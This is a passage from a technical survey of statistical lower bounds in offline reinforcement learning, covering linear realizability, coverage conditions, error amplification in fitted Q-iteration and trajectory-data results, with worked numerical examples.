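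Over many steps, the natural method is least-squares policy evaluation, which estimates a given policy's return by working backwards. It fits the last step's coefficients to the observed rewards, uses the fitted function to label the previous step's data, fits again, and so on. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that the errors can multiply instead of adding up, even though each regression is as easy as the single one above, and that no other method avoids the problem. If the errors only added up, ten regressions would produce about ten times the error of one, or 0.03 in the example.

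### The hard instance

Let d be even and m = d/2. Each of the H levels has m ordinary states, numbered 1 to m, and one special state. From ordinary state c, action 1 leads to the special state of the next level, and action 2 leads to ordinary state c of the next level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state, so the process never returns to an ordinary state.

The rewards depend on a number r₀, which is 0 in one environment and m^(−H/2) in the other. The features are the same in both. In the table, eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere.

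| Pair at level h | Feature vector | Mean reward, h < H | Mean reward, h = H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state c, action 1 | e_c | 0 | r₀ |
| Ordinary state c, action 2 | e_(m+c) | 0 | r₀ |
| Special state, either action | (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m | r₀(√m − 1) · m^((H−h)/2) | r₀√m |

The only randomness is in the ordinary states of the last level, where the reward is +1 with probability (1 + r₀)/2 and −1 otherwise.

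We can compute the values by working backwards. The last special state is worth r₀√m. The one before it yields r₀(√m − 1)√m and then r₀√m, for a total of r₀m. In general, the special state of level h is worth r₀ · m^((H−h+1)/2). Before the last level, action 1 in an ordinary state yields no reward and leads to the next special state, so at level h it is worth r₀ · m^((H−h)/2). At every level, the special state is worth √m times as much as action 1 in an ordinary state.

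Linear values require exactly this ratio. If each of the first m coefficients at level h is v = r₀ · m^((H−h)/2), the value of action 1 in an ordinary state, then the prediction for the special state is m · v/√m = √m · v, which is correct. Only action 2 in ordinary state c uses coordinate m + c, so that coefficient can equal the action's value under any policy. Every policy's value function is therefore linear in the features, and all-policy realizability holds.

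At each level, the data contain the d ordinary pairs equally often and never contain the special state. The feature covariance matrix is the average of eᵢeᵢᵀ over the d coordinates, which is I/d, so all its eigenvalues are 1/d. No dataset has better feature coverage, because feature vectors have length at most one, which limits the sum of the d eigenvalues to 1 and the smallest to 1/d.

Let the episode start in the special state of level 1. Every policy then has the same return, r₀ · m^(H/2), which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The two environments have the same transitions, and ordinary states earn nothing before the last level in either. The data differ only in the rewards of the last level, whose mean is 0 in one case and m^(−H/2) in the other. Each of these rewards adds about r₀²/2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so distinguishing the environments takes on the order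 of 1/r₀² samples. Any algorithm that estimates the return to within 1/2 with probability 0.9 therefore needs on the order of

m^H = (d/2)^H

samples. The environment itself is small, with only (d/2 + 1)H states.

### Ten steps and twenty steps

With d = 8 and H = 10, each level has four ordinary states and one special state, for 50 states in all. Since √m = 2, each level doubles the value. In the environment with a positive reward, r₀ = 4⁻⁵ = 1/1024, and the values are as follows.

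| Level | Ordinary state, action 1 | Reward in special state | Value of special state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1024 | 2/1024 | 2/1024 |
| 9 | 2/1024 | 2/1024 | 4/1024 |
| 8 | 4/1024 | 4/1024 | 8/1024 |
| 5 | 32/1024 | 32/1024 | 64/1024 |
| 1 | 512/1024 | 512/1024 | 1 |

The learner has to tell a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 50.05% of the time. The average of n rewards has a standard error of 1/√n, which falls to 1/1024 only at n = 1,048,576. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, keeping the chance of error to 10% in each environment requires about 1.9 million samples from the last level.

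With H = 20, the environment has 100 states, r₀ is 1/1,048,576, and the number of samples is about 1.1 trillion. Doubling the horizon squares the number of samples. In both cases, a single record of the special state at level 1 would be enough to tell the two environments apart, because its reward is 1/2 in one and 0 in the other.

Wang and colleagues extend the result from estimating a return to choosing a policy by adding a decision at the start. One action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The other leads into the hard instance, which is worth 0 or 1. The wrong choice reduces the return by 0.5 in either environment, so a learner that cannot tell the environments apart has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. With 10,000 samples from the last level and H = 10, the divergence is about 0.005, and by Pinsker's inequality the worst-case regret is still at least 0.23.

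Assuming single-policy coverage would rule out this problem, as it does the bandit with an untried arm. When the hard instance has optimal value 1, the best policy visits special states that are absent from the data, so its coverage coefficient is infinite.

The dataset looks artificial because an episode that starts in a special state never reaches an ordinary one, so nobody could have collected these data by acting from the start. Wang and colleagues answer this objection with a variant in which a fixed policy generates the data. All rewards are known and are nonzero only in two states of the last level, but the transitions are uncertain. The covariance matrix is again I/d, and the proof gives a bound of order (d/2 − 1)^(H−2). Recording whole episodes would not help, since the two environments differ only in one transition near the end of some episodes. The variant is weaker in that it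 assumes linear values only for the target policy. It also cannot make every policy hard to evaluate, since one can evaluate the policy that generated the data by averaging its returns.

### How regression amplifies the errors

In the hard instance, least-squares policy evaluation multiplies its error by √m each time it moves back a level. Suppose its estimate for the special state of some level is too high by x. At the level before, every record of action 1 leads to that state and receives the same label, so the first m coefficients are all too high by x. The prediction for the special state of that earlier level is the sum of these m coefficients divided by √m, so it is too high by √m · x. The data contain no records of special states that could correct this error.

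Bellman completeness would prevent this growth in error. An exact Bellman update carries an error of x back to the earlier special state without changing its size, but the updated function is not linear in the features unless x is zero. The regression replaces it with the linear function that matches the ordinary states, which has an error of √m · x in the special state.

With n records per level, the estimate for the last special state has variance d/n, as in the one-step problem. Each of the H − 1 earlier levels multiplies the variance by m, so the final estimate has variance 2m^H/n. For d = 8, H = 10 and n = 1,048,576, the standard error is about 1.4, compared with 0.003 for a single step. The estimate is unbiased but too noisy to show whether the return is 0 or 1.

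For the general case, Wang and colleagues define a shift factor C_h for each level h. It compares the data at level h with the state-action pairs reached by moving one step forward from the records of level h − 1 and letting the target policy choose the next action. C_h is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the mean squared feature of these pairs is at most C_h times that of the data. At the first level, the starting pair replaces them. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the product C₁ · C₂ · … · C_H, multiplied by factors polynomial in d and H and by a factor that falls as 1/√n up to logarithms.

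In the example, let the target policy always choose action 2. Half of the records at each level lead to a special state, so the mean squared feature in that state's direction is 1/2, compared with 1/8 in the data. The shift factor is therefore 4 at each level from 2 to 10. At level 1 it is 8, because the episode always starts in the special state. The product of these factors is 8 × 4⁹ = 2,097,152, and dividing it by n gives the variance computed above.

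If the data come from the target policy, all the factors equal 1 and the error does not grow. Feature coverage of 1/d guarantees only that each factor is at most d. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to 6.7, and a factor of 2 to about a million. The data must therefore closely resemble the target policy's visits at every step, which defeats much of the purpose of learning from other people's decisions.

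### Repeated regression in discounted problems

Fitted Q-iteration with a fixed target policy has the same weakness in discounted problems, where it repeats the same regression many times. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error growth depends on the matrix γΣ⁻¹Σ′, where Σ′ is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s′, a′)ᵀ over the data and the policy's next actions. If the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 1, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

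A problem with two states and one feature shows how. State A has feature 0.5, gives a reward of −0.4 and leads to state B. State B has feature 1, gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to itself. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 1 and A is worth −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, so the values are linear with θ = 1. If the data contain only A, each round of fitted Q-iteration computes

θ_new = (−0.4 + 0.9θ)/0.5

and multiplies the error by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Starting from θ = 0, the estimate after ten rounds is about −356.

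The data nevertheless contain the information needed. The equation 0.5θ = −0.4 + 0.9θ has the single solution θ = 1, and least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) finds it by solving the equation directly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD works whenever the matrix I − γΣ⁻¹Σ′ is invertible, a strictly weaker condition than the one for fitted Q-iteration. If the matrix is not invertible, a broad class of linear estimators fails even with infinite data. Divergence of fitted Q-iteration is therefore not by itself evidence that a problem is unsolvable, whereas the (d/2)^H bound applies to every algorithm.

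Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, looked for this growth in six standard control tasks. Their features came from the last hidden layer of a network that had learned the same task online. They started with a million samples from the target policy and broadened the coverage by adding data from other policies, keeping all the original samples. In the Walker2d task, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, adding two million samples from random behaviour raised LSTD's root-mean-square error from about 14 to 68. The true values averaged about 337.

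The researchers also mixed in data from worse policies and compared the error of fitted Q-iteration with the true difference in value between the target policy and the worse one. The error was larger than this difference in 19 of 24 comparisons and exceeded 1,000 in nine of them. These results used the most favourable regularization setting, which a real offline learner could not have identified. They do not show that the tasks were statistically hard, because a suitable estimator could have relied on the million samples from the target policy. The learned features may also have represented the values only approximately, which is a separate source of error.

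Long horizons also cause problems for neural networks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline algorithms on up to a billion transitions from simulated robotics tasks. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. In a separate test on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states, a method that updated its estimates from rewards 64 steps ahead maintained its performance better than one that looked one step ahead. They attribute this to errors that accumulate through repeated updates. Their data had good coverage by design, and methods that shortened the horizon did much better on the same data, so the failures are due to the algorithms rather than a lower bound.

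### Two states and infinite data

The (d/2)^H bound is finite, so enough data would solve the hard instance. In discounted problems, even unlimited data may not be enough. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with only two states and one feature. State A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives an unknown reward r at every step and leads to itself. The features are γ for A and 1 for B, and the data contain only A.

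B is worth r/(1−γ) and A is worth γ times as much, so the values are linear in the feature for any r. With γ = 0.9, the feature covariance is 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. But the only equation the data provide is 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9θ, which every θ satisfies. The quantity I − γΣ⁻¹Σ′ is zero, so LSTD cannot invert it to find θ.

Adding a second action in A, leading to a state C with its own unknown reward r′, turns this into a decision problem. The features become two-dimensional, with one coordinate for each action and the state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, each action can independently be worth anything from 0 to 9. If one of r and r′ is 1 and the other is 0, the learner can only guess, and its worst-case regret is at least 4.5 even with infinite data. A is the only state with a choice of actions, so the action values are the same for every policy and all-policy realizability holds. Using d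 copies of the two-state example extends the failure to any dimension d, with a smallest eigenvalue of γ²/d.

The smallest eigenvalue is therefore a poor measure of coverage in such problems. The 2026 analysis by Amortila and colleagues replaces it with a coefficient that also depends on how the features change from one step to the next. This coefficient grows without bound as the matrix Σ − γΣ′ approaches zero in the direction that matters for the return.

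Nothing similar can happen with a finite horizon. At the last step, the values are expected rewards, so infinite data with feature coverage determine the last coefficients exactly, then those of each earlier step in turn. Cutting the two-state example off after H steps breaks its assumption that values are linear in the features. At the last step A is worth 0 and B is worth r, and no linear function with a feature of γ for A can produce both values unless r is zero. Amortila, Jiang and Xie leave open whether this points to a fundamental difference between the two settings, which theorists usually treat as interchangeable.

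### When the learner may choose the data

In both constructions, better data would solve the problem. The hard instance with d = 8 and H = 10 has only 100 state-action pairs, and trying each of them would reveal the rewards of the special states. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) gives a construction in which even well-chosen data does not solve the problem. A helper who knows the whole class of environments, but not which one is the true one, chooses the state-action pairs in advance. The learner then observes the exact reward and transition probabilities at each chosen pair, as if it had infinitely many samples there.

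One of the constructions has a start state, an intermediate state and a terminal state. In the start state, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a with nonnegative coordinates and length at most one, which is also its feature vector. (The safe action has an extra coordinate of its own.) For a hidden unit vector w, action a leads to the intermediate state with probability aᵀw/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise to the terminal state. The vector actions are also available in the intermediate state and have the same effects there. In one version of the environment, action a gives a reward of max(aᵀw − γ, 0), and in the other, all vector actions give 0.

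In the version with rewards, action a has value aᵀw. If aᵀw is below γ, the action gives no immediate reward but leads to the intermediate state, which has value 1, with probability aᵀw/γ. If aᵀw is above γ, the action gives an immediate reward of aᵀw − γ, followed by a discounted value of γ. The best action is w, with a return of 1. In the version without rewards, the safe action is best. In both versions, choosing wrongly between the safe action and the vector actions lowers the return by at least 1/2.

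The versions differ only at actions with aᵀw above γ, which form a small cap around w. Outside the cap, the Bellman equation constrains θ only through the difference between a's feature vector and the discounted average of the next feature vector. If the next action is w, this difference is a − (aᵀw)w, which has no component along w. The data can therefore contain d perpendicular feature vectors and still give no information about θ along w. Zanette attributes the difficulty to bootstrapping, which defines a state's value through the value of its successors, rather than to noise magnified by extrapolation.

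The helper does not know where the cap is, and placing an action in every possible cap takes exponentially many actions. For d = 21, the geometric argument gives a lower bound of about 275 billion pairs at γ = 0.99 but only about 40 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is severe only when the horizon is long. A related construction, in which the helper may choose any pairs without having to reach them by following a policy, gives an exponential bound even when the values of all policies are linear.

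A learner that can adapt needs only d + 1 queries. It first tries the vectors γe₁ through γe_d, and the d transition probabilities it observes are the coordinates of w. It then tries w itself, where the reward is 1 − γ in one version and 0 in the other. However, *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that online learning, which is adaptive, can also take exponentially many samples when the number of actions is exponential and only the optimal values are known to be linear.

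### The missing assumption

All of these constructions violate full coverage. The data omit the special states in the finite-horizon instance and states B and C in the discounted one, although policies visit them. Foster and colleagues point out that no data distribution provides full coverage in Zanette's family. They describe the underlying problem as under-coverage, since data can vary in every feature direction and still miss the states that determine the return.

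The results therefore rule out feature coverage as a sufficient condition, even with linear values for every policy, but they do not settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture that realizability is insufficient under full coverage. The answer depends on the type of data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) proves that if the data consist of complete episodes with full coverage and the values of all policies are linear, a number of episodes polynomial in d, H, C and 1/ε is enough. For independent tuples, a proof of the conjecture needs a source of difficulty other than reachable states missing from the data, because full coverage rules those out.

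## Data that mix relevant and irrelevant states

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability is not enough under full coverage, and Foster and colleagues proved this two years later. In their construction, the data cover every relevant state but also include many irrelevant ones, and the learner cannot tell which are which.

### Two kinds of proof that could not work

Chen and Jiang's conjecture concerns a learner that is given a class F consisting of the Q⋆ of every environment in some family. The learner sees each state s only through that state's value profile, which lists f(s, a) for every f in F and every action a. They conjectured that for some family, no such learner succeeds with a number of samples polynomial in C, 1/(1−γ), ln |F|, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. They also showed that two natural ways of proving this must fail.

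Most lower bounds use a family of exponentially many environments, as in the tree example. But a learner that knows the family 𝓜 can build the two function classes used in that example, so a least-squares method succeeds with on the order of

C · ln(|𝓜|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

samples. A family of 2^H environments therefore contributes only a factor of about H. The restriction to value profiles is an attempt to stop the learner from using such knowledge.

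The other approach uses a small environment and value profiles that hide the states' identities. Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example of this kind, in which two environments look the same to the learner but a certain function has different Bellman errors in them. However, the class in that example does not contain the true values, and Chen and Jiang prove that this is unavoidable. If Q⋆ is in the class, two states with the same profile also have the same optimal values, so the learner can merge them, estimate a model of the merged states and follow the best policy in that model. When every state-action pair makes up a reasonable share of the data, this requires a number of samples polynomial in the number of states and actions.

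A hard family with evenly spread data would thus need a huge number of states and a number of environments whose logarithm is also huge.

### One decision and a hidden subset

The environments of Foster and colleagues have S states: a start state, four terminal states W, X, Y and Z, and S − 5 intermediate states. A hidden subset of the intermediate states are called planted states, and the rest are decoys, which no policy can reach. The two actions differ only at the start, where the safe action leads to W and the gamble leads to a random planted state.

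A planted state leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. A decoy leads to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The process then stays in the terminal state forever and collects the same reward at every step: 1 in X, 0 in Y, 3γ/8 in W and α/β in Z. A decoy is worth as much as a planted state because β · (α/β) = α, so the values do not depend on which states are planted.

θ is the fraction of intermediate states that are planted. There are two families of environments, and each contains one environment for every possible planted subset of the right size. The values in the table are for γ = 0.9.

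| | Low family | High family |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share θ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability α that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability β that a decoy leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of any intermediate state | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| Value of the safe action | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of the gamble | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The safe action is worth as much as a gamble that reaches X 37.5% of the time. The actual gamble reaches X 25% of the time in the low family, where the safe action is better, and 50% of the time in the high family, where the gamble is better. Choosing the wrong action lowers the value by about 1.01 in either family.

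All environments in the same family have the same Q⋆, so the class F needs only two functions. Since later actions have no effect, these functions are also the Q-functions of every policy, and all-policy realizability holds.

One eighth of the data come from the start state, half from the intermediate states and three eighths from W, X and Y. Within each group, all states and both actions are equally common. The data contain no records from Z, but this does not affect coverage because no policy reaches Z. Each action in the start state and in W, X and Y has a frequency of 1/16, so its coverage ratio is at most 16. In the high family, the gamble reaches each planted state with probability 4/(S − 5), and each action there has a frequency of 1/(4(S − 5)) in the data, so the ratio is again at most 16. Full coverage therefore holds with C = 16 for any number of states.

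### Why single records do not help

A record from a randomly chosen intermediate state ends in X with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in the low family and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in the high family. It ends in Z with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 in the low family and 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 in the high family. In both families, the remaining half of the records end in Y. The rewards do not distinguish the families either. Only the reward in Z differs between them, and it never appears in the data because each record contains only the reward of its starting state and no record starts in Z.

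The construction works with any numbers for which θα and (1−θ)β are the same in both families and the reward in W lies between the two values of γα.

To tell the families apart, the learner has to link records that involve the same intermediate state. For example, a record of the gamble identifies one planted state, and a record that starts from that state then shows where a planted state leads. Two records that start from the same intermediate state also help, even if the learner does not know whether the state is planted:

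| Where the two records end | Low family | High family |
|---|---|---|
| Both in X | 1/32 | 2/32 |
| One in X, one in Y | 6/32 | 4/32 |
| Both in Y | 10/32 | 8/32 |
| One in Y, one in Z | 6/32 | 12/32 |
| Both in Z | 9/32 | 6/32 |

If the two records start from different states, the probabilities are nearly the same in both families. Links between records are rare when there are many states. With a million intermediate states and 1,000 records, about 500 records start from an intermediate state and about 62 show the result of a gamble. About 85% of such datasets contain no link.

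### The theorem

Foster and colleagues state the result as follows. For every S ≥ 9 and every γ between 1/2 and 1, there is a family of environments with at most S states and two actions, a class of two functions and a data distribution such that

- the class contains the Q-function of every policy in every environment, and full coverage holds with C ≤ 16;
- every algorithm that uses fewer than c · S^(1/3) samples has an expected regret of at least c′/(1−γ) in some environment, where c and c′ are positive constants.

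The proof averages the distribution of the dataset over all planted subsets in each family. It compares both averages with a reference environment in which every intermediate state leads to X, Z and Y with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. The distance from the reference depends on the overlap between two randomly chosen planted subsets. Pairs that overlap exactly as much as expected by chance contribute nothing. With n samples, a relative excess of about 1/n begins to matter. The probability of a larger excess is at most about exp(−S/n²), but such pairs can contribute an amount exponential in n. The bound therefore holds if S/n² is larger than n, or equivalently if n is smaller than the cube root of S, up to constants.

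With the constants from the proof, the expected regret is at least γ²/(32(1−γ)) whenever n is at most ∛(S−5)/20. For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.25. For the bound to hold at n = 1,000, there must be about 8 trillion states, which is far fewer than the 10⁹⁴ in the earlier 20-word example. With 10⁹⁴ states, the bound holds up to about 10³⁰ samples.

The exponent 1/3 may not be the best possible, but for this family the best exponent is at most 1/2. With a million intermediate states and 40,000 records, about 50 pairs of records link a gamble to the next transition of the same planted state. About 25% of these transitions end in X in the low family and 50% in the high family, so the learner will usually identify the right family. The number of samples needed is therefore at most of order √S. A lower bound that grows as any positive power of S rules out sample-efficient learning, because C, ln |F|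 and the effective horizon stay fixed while S grows.

The construction avoids both obstacles that Chen and Jiang found. The logarithm of the number of possible planted subsets is proportional to S, so knowing the family does not help much. Merging all the intermediate states would give the right values if the learner knew the reward in Z, but the data do not include Z. The merged state would be worth 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4 of X's discounted value in the low family and 1/8 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2 in the high family. The learner can also see the identity of every state, so the theorem does not depend on hiding the states behind value profiles.

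The argument works without a long horizon or a high dimension. Without the repeated rewards in the terminal states, it works for episodes of three steps. Using the two candidate functions as features also makes every policy's values linear with d = 2. The earlier bound of (d/2)^H equals 1 when d = 2, so it is trivial in this case.

The construction also extends to small regret. If the process starts in the original start state with probability ε and otherwise in a state where nothing ever happens, the regret from a wrong choice is multiplied by ε, but only a fraction ε of the data is useful. Reducing the regret to a small multiple of ε/(1−γ) therefore requires on the order of S^(1/3)/ε samples.

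### When extra data are harmful

Foster and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call over-coverage. The coverage coefficient limits how rare a relevant state can be in the data, but not how many irrelevant states the data may contain. With C = 16, up to 15/16 of the data may come from states that no policy visits. A learner can normally ignore irrelevant records, but here it does not know which ones they are.

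Without the decoys in the data, the problem would be easy, because the share of intermediate records that end in X would be α. Interaction would also make it easy, because a learner that tries the gamble 50 times and counts how often it reaches X can tell 25% from 50% with an error probability below 5%, regardless of the number of states. The gap between offline and online learning can therefore be arbitrarily large, even with full coverage and only two candidate functions.

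Bellman completeness fails in this construction. With γ = 0.9, applying the Bellman update of a high-family environment to the low family's Q-function gives 4.5 at the planted states and 1.5 at the decoys, so each planted subset gives a different function. Even 100 intermediate states have about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets of size 25. A complete class would have to contain all these functions, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to S. Stronger coverage assumptions can also remove the difficulty. For example, an assumption could require data from every state that any action, recorded or not, can lead to, even if no policy can take that action. The data would then have to include Z.

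### Why the transitions must be random

A learner could search F directly by comparing each function with its own labels. For γ = 0.9, the low family's function predicts 2.25 at every intermediate state. Its labels are 9 for X, 3 for Z and 0 for Y, which average 9/8 + 9/8 = 2.25. The high family's function predicts 4.5. Its labels are 9 for X and Z and 0 for Y, which average 4.5. Each function therefore matches its labels on average, whichever family contains the true environment.

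Least squares still favors the low family's function, but only because its labels have lower variance. At the intermediate states, this variance alone produces an average squared error of about 8.4 for the low family's function and 20.25 for the high family's. Both functions have zero error at all other states in the data. A learner that minimizes the squared error therefore always ends up with the low family's function and the safe action. In the high family, its regret is 1.01 even with unlimited data.

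If transitions are deterministic, the variance term disappears. Q⋆ then has the lowest possible loss, and the same least-squares method finds a good policy given only full coverage and realizability. Random rewards do not change this, because they add the same amount to every function's loss. Foster and colleagues point out that no family of environments with deterministic transitions could have been used to prove the conjecture.

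The construction needs randomness to keep the values of the intermediate states equal. If each intermediate state always led to X or always led to Y, its value with γ = 0.9 would be 9 or 0, respectively. F would then need a different function for each possible arrangement, so ln |F| would grow in proportion to S and the bound would no longer rule out sample efficiency.

### Data that a policy could have produced

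One objection to this construction is that data collected by acting in the environment do not contain unreachable states. Making the decoys easy to reach would not fix the construction, because Z would then be easy to reach too. Full coverage would then require a fair number of records from Z, and the learner could tell from a single one whether the reward there is 1/3 or 1.

Foster and colleagues solve this problem by making Z reachable but very rare. They arrange the intermediate states in L layers, each with its own hidden planted subset. Half the time, the gamble leads directly to X or Y. Otherwise, it leads to a random state in layer l with probability 1/2^l, or to Z with the remaining probability 1/2^L. Planted states lead to X or Y, as before. Decoys lead to Y or to a planted state in the next layer, and only the decoys in the last layer lead to Z.

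The data come from the first two steps of a policy that chooses actions at random. A record starts from Z with probability 1/(8 · 2^L), and the coverage coefficient C is at most 32L. With L = 20, only about one record in 8.4 million starts from Z, while C is at most 640. Without a record from Z, a learner cannot work out the value of the last layer, so it cannot work out the value of the layer before it, and so on back to the start.

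Policies can now reach every state, but not at every step. At the second step, the gamble can lead to any planted or decoy state in a layer. At the third step, the only intermediate states a policy can reach are planted ones. Records from the third step would therefore distinguish planted states from decoys, but the data contain none. Foster and colleagues call this weak over-coverage. In strong over-coverage, the data include states that no policy can reach.

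Their second theorem holds for every S ≥ 9, every C ≥ 64 and every γ between 1/2 and 1. The class again has two functions and contains the Q-function of every policy, and the data distribution is a mixture of distributions that policies produce. Every algorithm with fewer than

c · min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }

samples has an expected regret of at least a constant c′ in some environment.

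This bound is weaker than the one for unreachable states, where C stays at 16. At C = 64, the term 2^(C/32) is 4, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. At C = 640, the term is about a million, and the bound is of that order if the effective horizon is at least 20 and there are enough states. The number of samples must grow either as a power of S or exponentially in C or the effective horizon, so learning is not sample-efficient.

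### Merging states that look the same

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) consider these data unnatural as well, because the learner sees only the first two steps of each episode. In a finite-horizon problem, the coverage coefficient compares the data with a policy's visits at each step, so data from two steps would not be enough. Jia and colleagues therefore require data from every step of each episode, collected by a single logging policy. Their results concern policy evaluation with a class F that contains the evaluated policy's Q-function.

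They start by observing that in a very large environment, almost every state appears in the data at most once. If no function in F distinguishes two such states, the learner has no basis for treating them differently. The best it can do is merge them into a group and estimate how often one group leads to another. These estimates weight the states in a group by how often they occur in the data, not by how often the evaluated policy visits them.

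The aggregated coverage coefficient applies the usual definition to this merged model. For each step and each set of groups, the probability that the evaluated policy π reaches the set in the merged model is divided by the share of that step's data that come from states in those groups and contain the action chosen by π. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all steps and all sets that π reaches with probability at least ε.

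In Foster and colleagues' first construction, the merged intermediate state leads to Z with probability 3/8. The data contain no records from Z, so the gamble's aggregated coefficient is infinite, although its ordinary coefficient is at most 16.

Jia and colleagues prove that this coefficient, C̄, determines whether evaluation is possible with a reasonable amount of data. For any given transition model, data distribution and way of grouping the states, they construct a class of evaluation problems for which every algorithm needs on the order of C̄/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. The construction changes the ordinary coefficient by at most a constant factor. They also show that an algorithm based on merging succeeds with on the order of C̄ · H⁶ · ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples, where C̄ is here the largest coefficient for any grouping that a pair of functions in F produces.

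The two coefficients can be very different even when the data come from a policy. In an example by Jia and colleagues, each step has three states, and the learner cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2. The evaluated policy always chooses action 1, which leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3. Action 2 leaves the process in state 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to state 3. The process never leaves state 3. It starts in state 1 with probability (H−1)/(2H), in state 2 with probability 1/(2H) and in state 3 with probability 1/2. The logging policy chooses action 1 with probability only 1/H².

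In reality, the evaluated policy is always in state 3 from the third step onward, and the data contain many records from that state. In the merged model, it appears to stay much longer in the group containing states 1 and 2, because most of the group's records come from state 1, where action 1 leads to another state in the group. With H = 20, the merged model gives the policy a probability of about 10% of still being in the group at step 19. Yet only about one in 500,000 records from that step comes from the group, and only one in 400 of those contains action 1.

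| Horizon | Ordinary coefficient | Aggregated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| H = 20 | about 14,000 | at least 20 million |
| H = 40 | about 120,000 | at least 70 trillion |

In general, the ordinary coefficient is of order H³, while the aggregated one grows exponentially with H. Evaluation can therefore take exponentially many samples even if the data come from every step of a single policy, the ordinary coefficient is moderate, and the class has only two functions.

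The aggregated coefficient can also be smaller than the ordinary one. If all states at each step belong to a single group, it does not matter how the policy moves between them, and the mismatch in states disappears.

### Whole trajectories

These results apply to data made up of separate records rather than whole trajectories. In the problems that Jia and colleagues build from the three-state example, whole trajectories would also show the learner how the state at one step depends on the actions at the two steps before it. Both constructions of Foster and colleagues would not work with whole trajectories, because only the first action matters in them and the learner could compare the average return after the safe action with the average return after the gamble.

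Jia and colleagues remove this advantage by replacing each step before the last with K substeps. In the first K − 1 substeps, action 1 keeps the current state, while action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The logging policy chooses each action with equal probability. Unless it chooses action 1 in all K − 1 substeps, the state in the last substep is independent of everything that happened before the first. With K = 21, the probability of choosing action 1 every time is about one in a million, so a whole trajectory is almost the same as a collection of separate records.

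The evaluated policy always chooses action 1, so the fresh draws never affect it and its return stays the same. The ordinary coverage coefficient at most doubles. One can also assemble artificial trajectories from separate records, so a method that evaluated policies efficiently from whole trajectories could do the same from separate records. The lower bound for separate records rules this out. Evaluation from whole trajectories therefore also takes exponentially many samples in the worst case, with C of order H³ and a class of two functions.

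The bound does not immediately extend to choosing a policy, because a learner may be able to find a good policy without knowing its return. Jia and colleagues left this case open. According to Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Liu and co-authors settled it in 2026 with a negative result for classes that contain only the best policy's Q-function.

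The answer changes if the values of all policies are linear in known features, as Tkachuk and Weisz assume in their positive result. Their method skips states in which the choice of action makes little difference and adds up the rewards along the way, which requires trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues reduce the number of trajectories by a factor of Cd and prove a similar result for evaluation, provided the learner knows the logging policy. The table summarizes the known results under full coverage, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

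| Data | What F contains | Evaluating a policy | Learning a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records, any distribution | Values of all policies | at least S^(1/3) | at least S^(1/3) |
| Whole trajectories | Values of the evaluated or best policy only | exponential in H | not sample-efficient |
| Whole trajectories | Values of all policies, linear in d features | C⁵H⁷d³/ε² is enough | C³H⁷d³/ε² is enough |

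The exponential lower bound and the positive result for evaluation are compatible because the function class of Jia and colleagues only has to contain the value function of one policy. The positive result assumes that the value functions of all policies are linear, which restricts the transitions much more, and a learner that sees whole trajectories can use this restriction.

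## Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Bellman completeness fails in Foster and colleagues' constructions, and Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, regard lower bounds of this kind as a motivation for assuming it. Completeness is enough for sample-efficient learning under full coverage, but real data rarely cover every policy. Golowich and Moitra show that for linear classes, completeness is still enough when the data cover only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that this result does not extend to general classes.

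### Two actions of equal value

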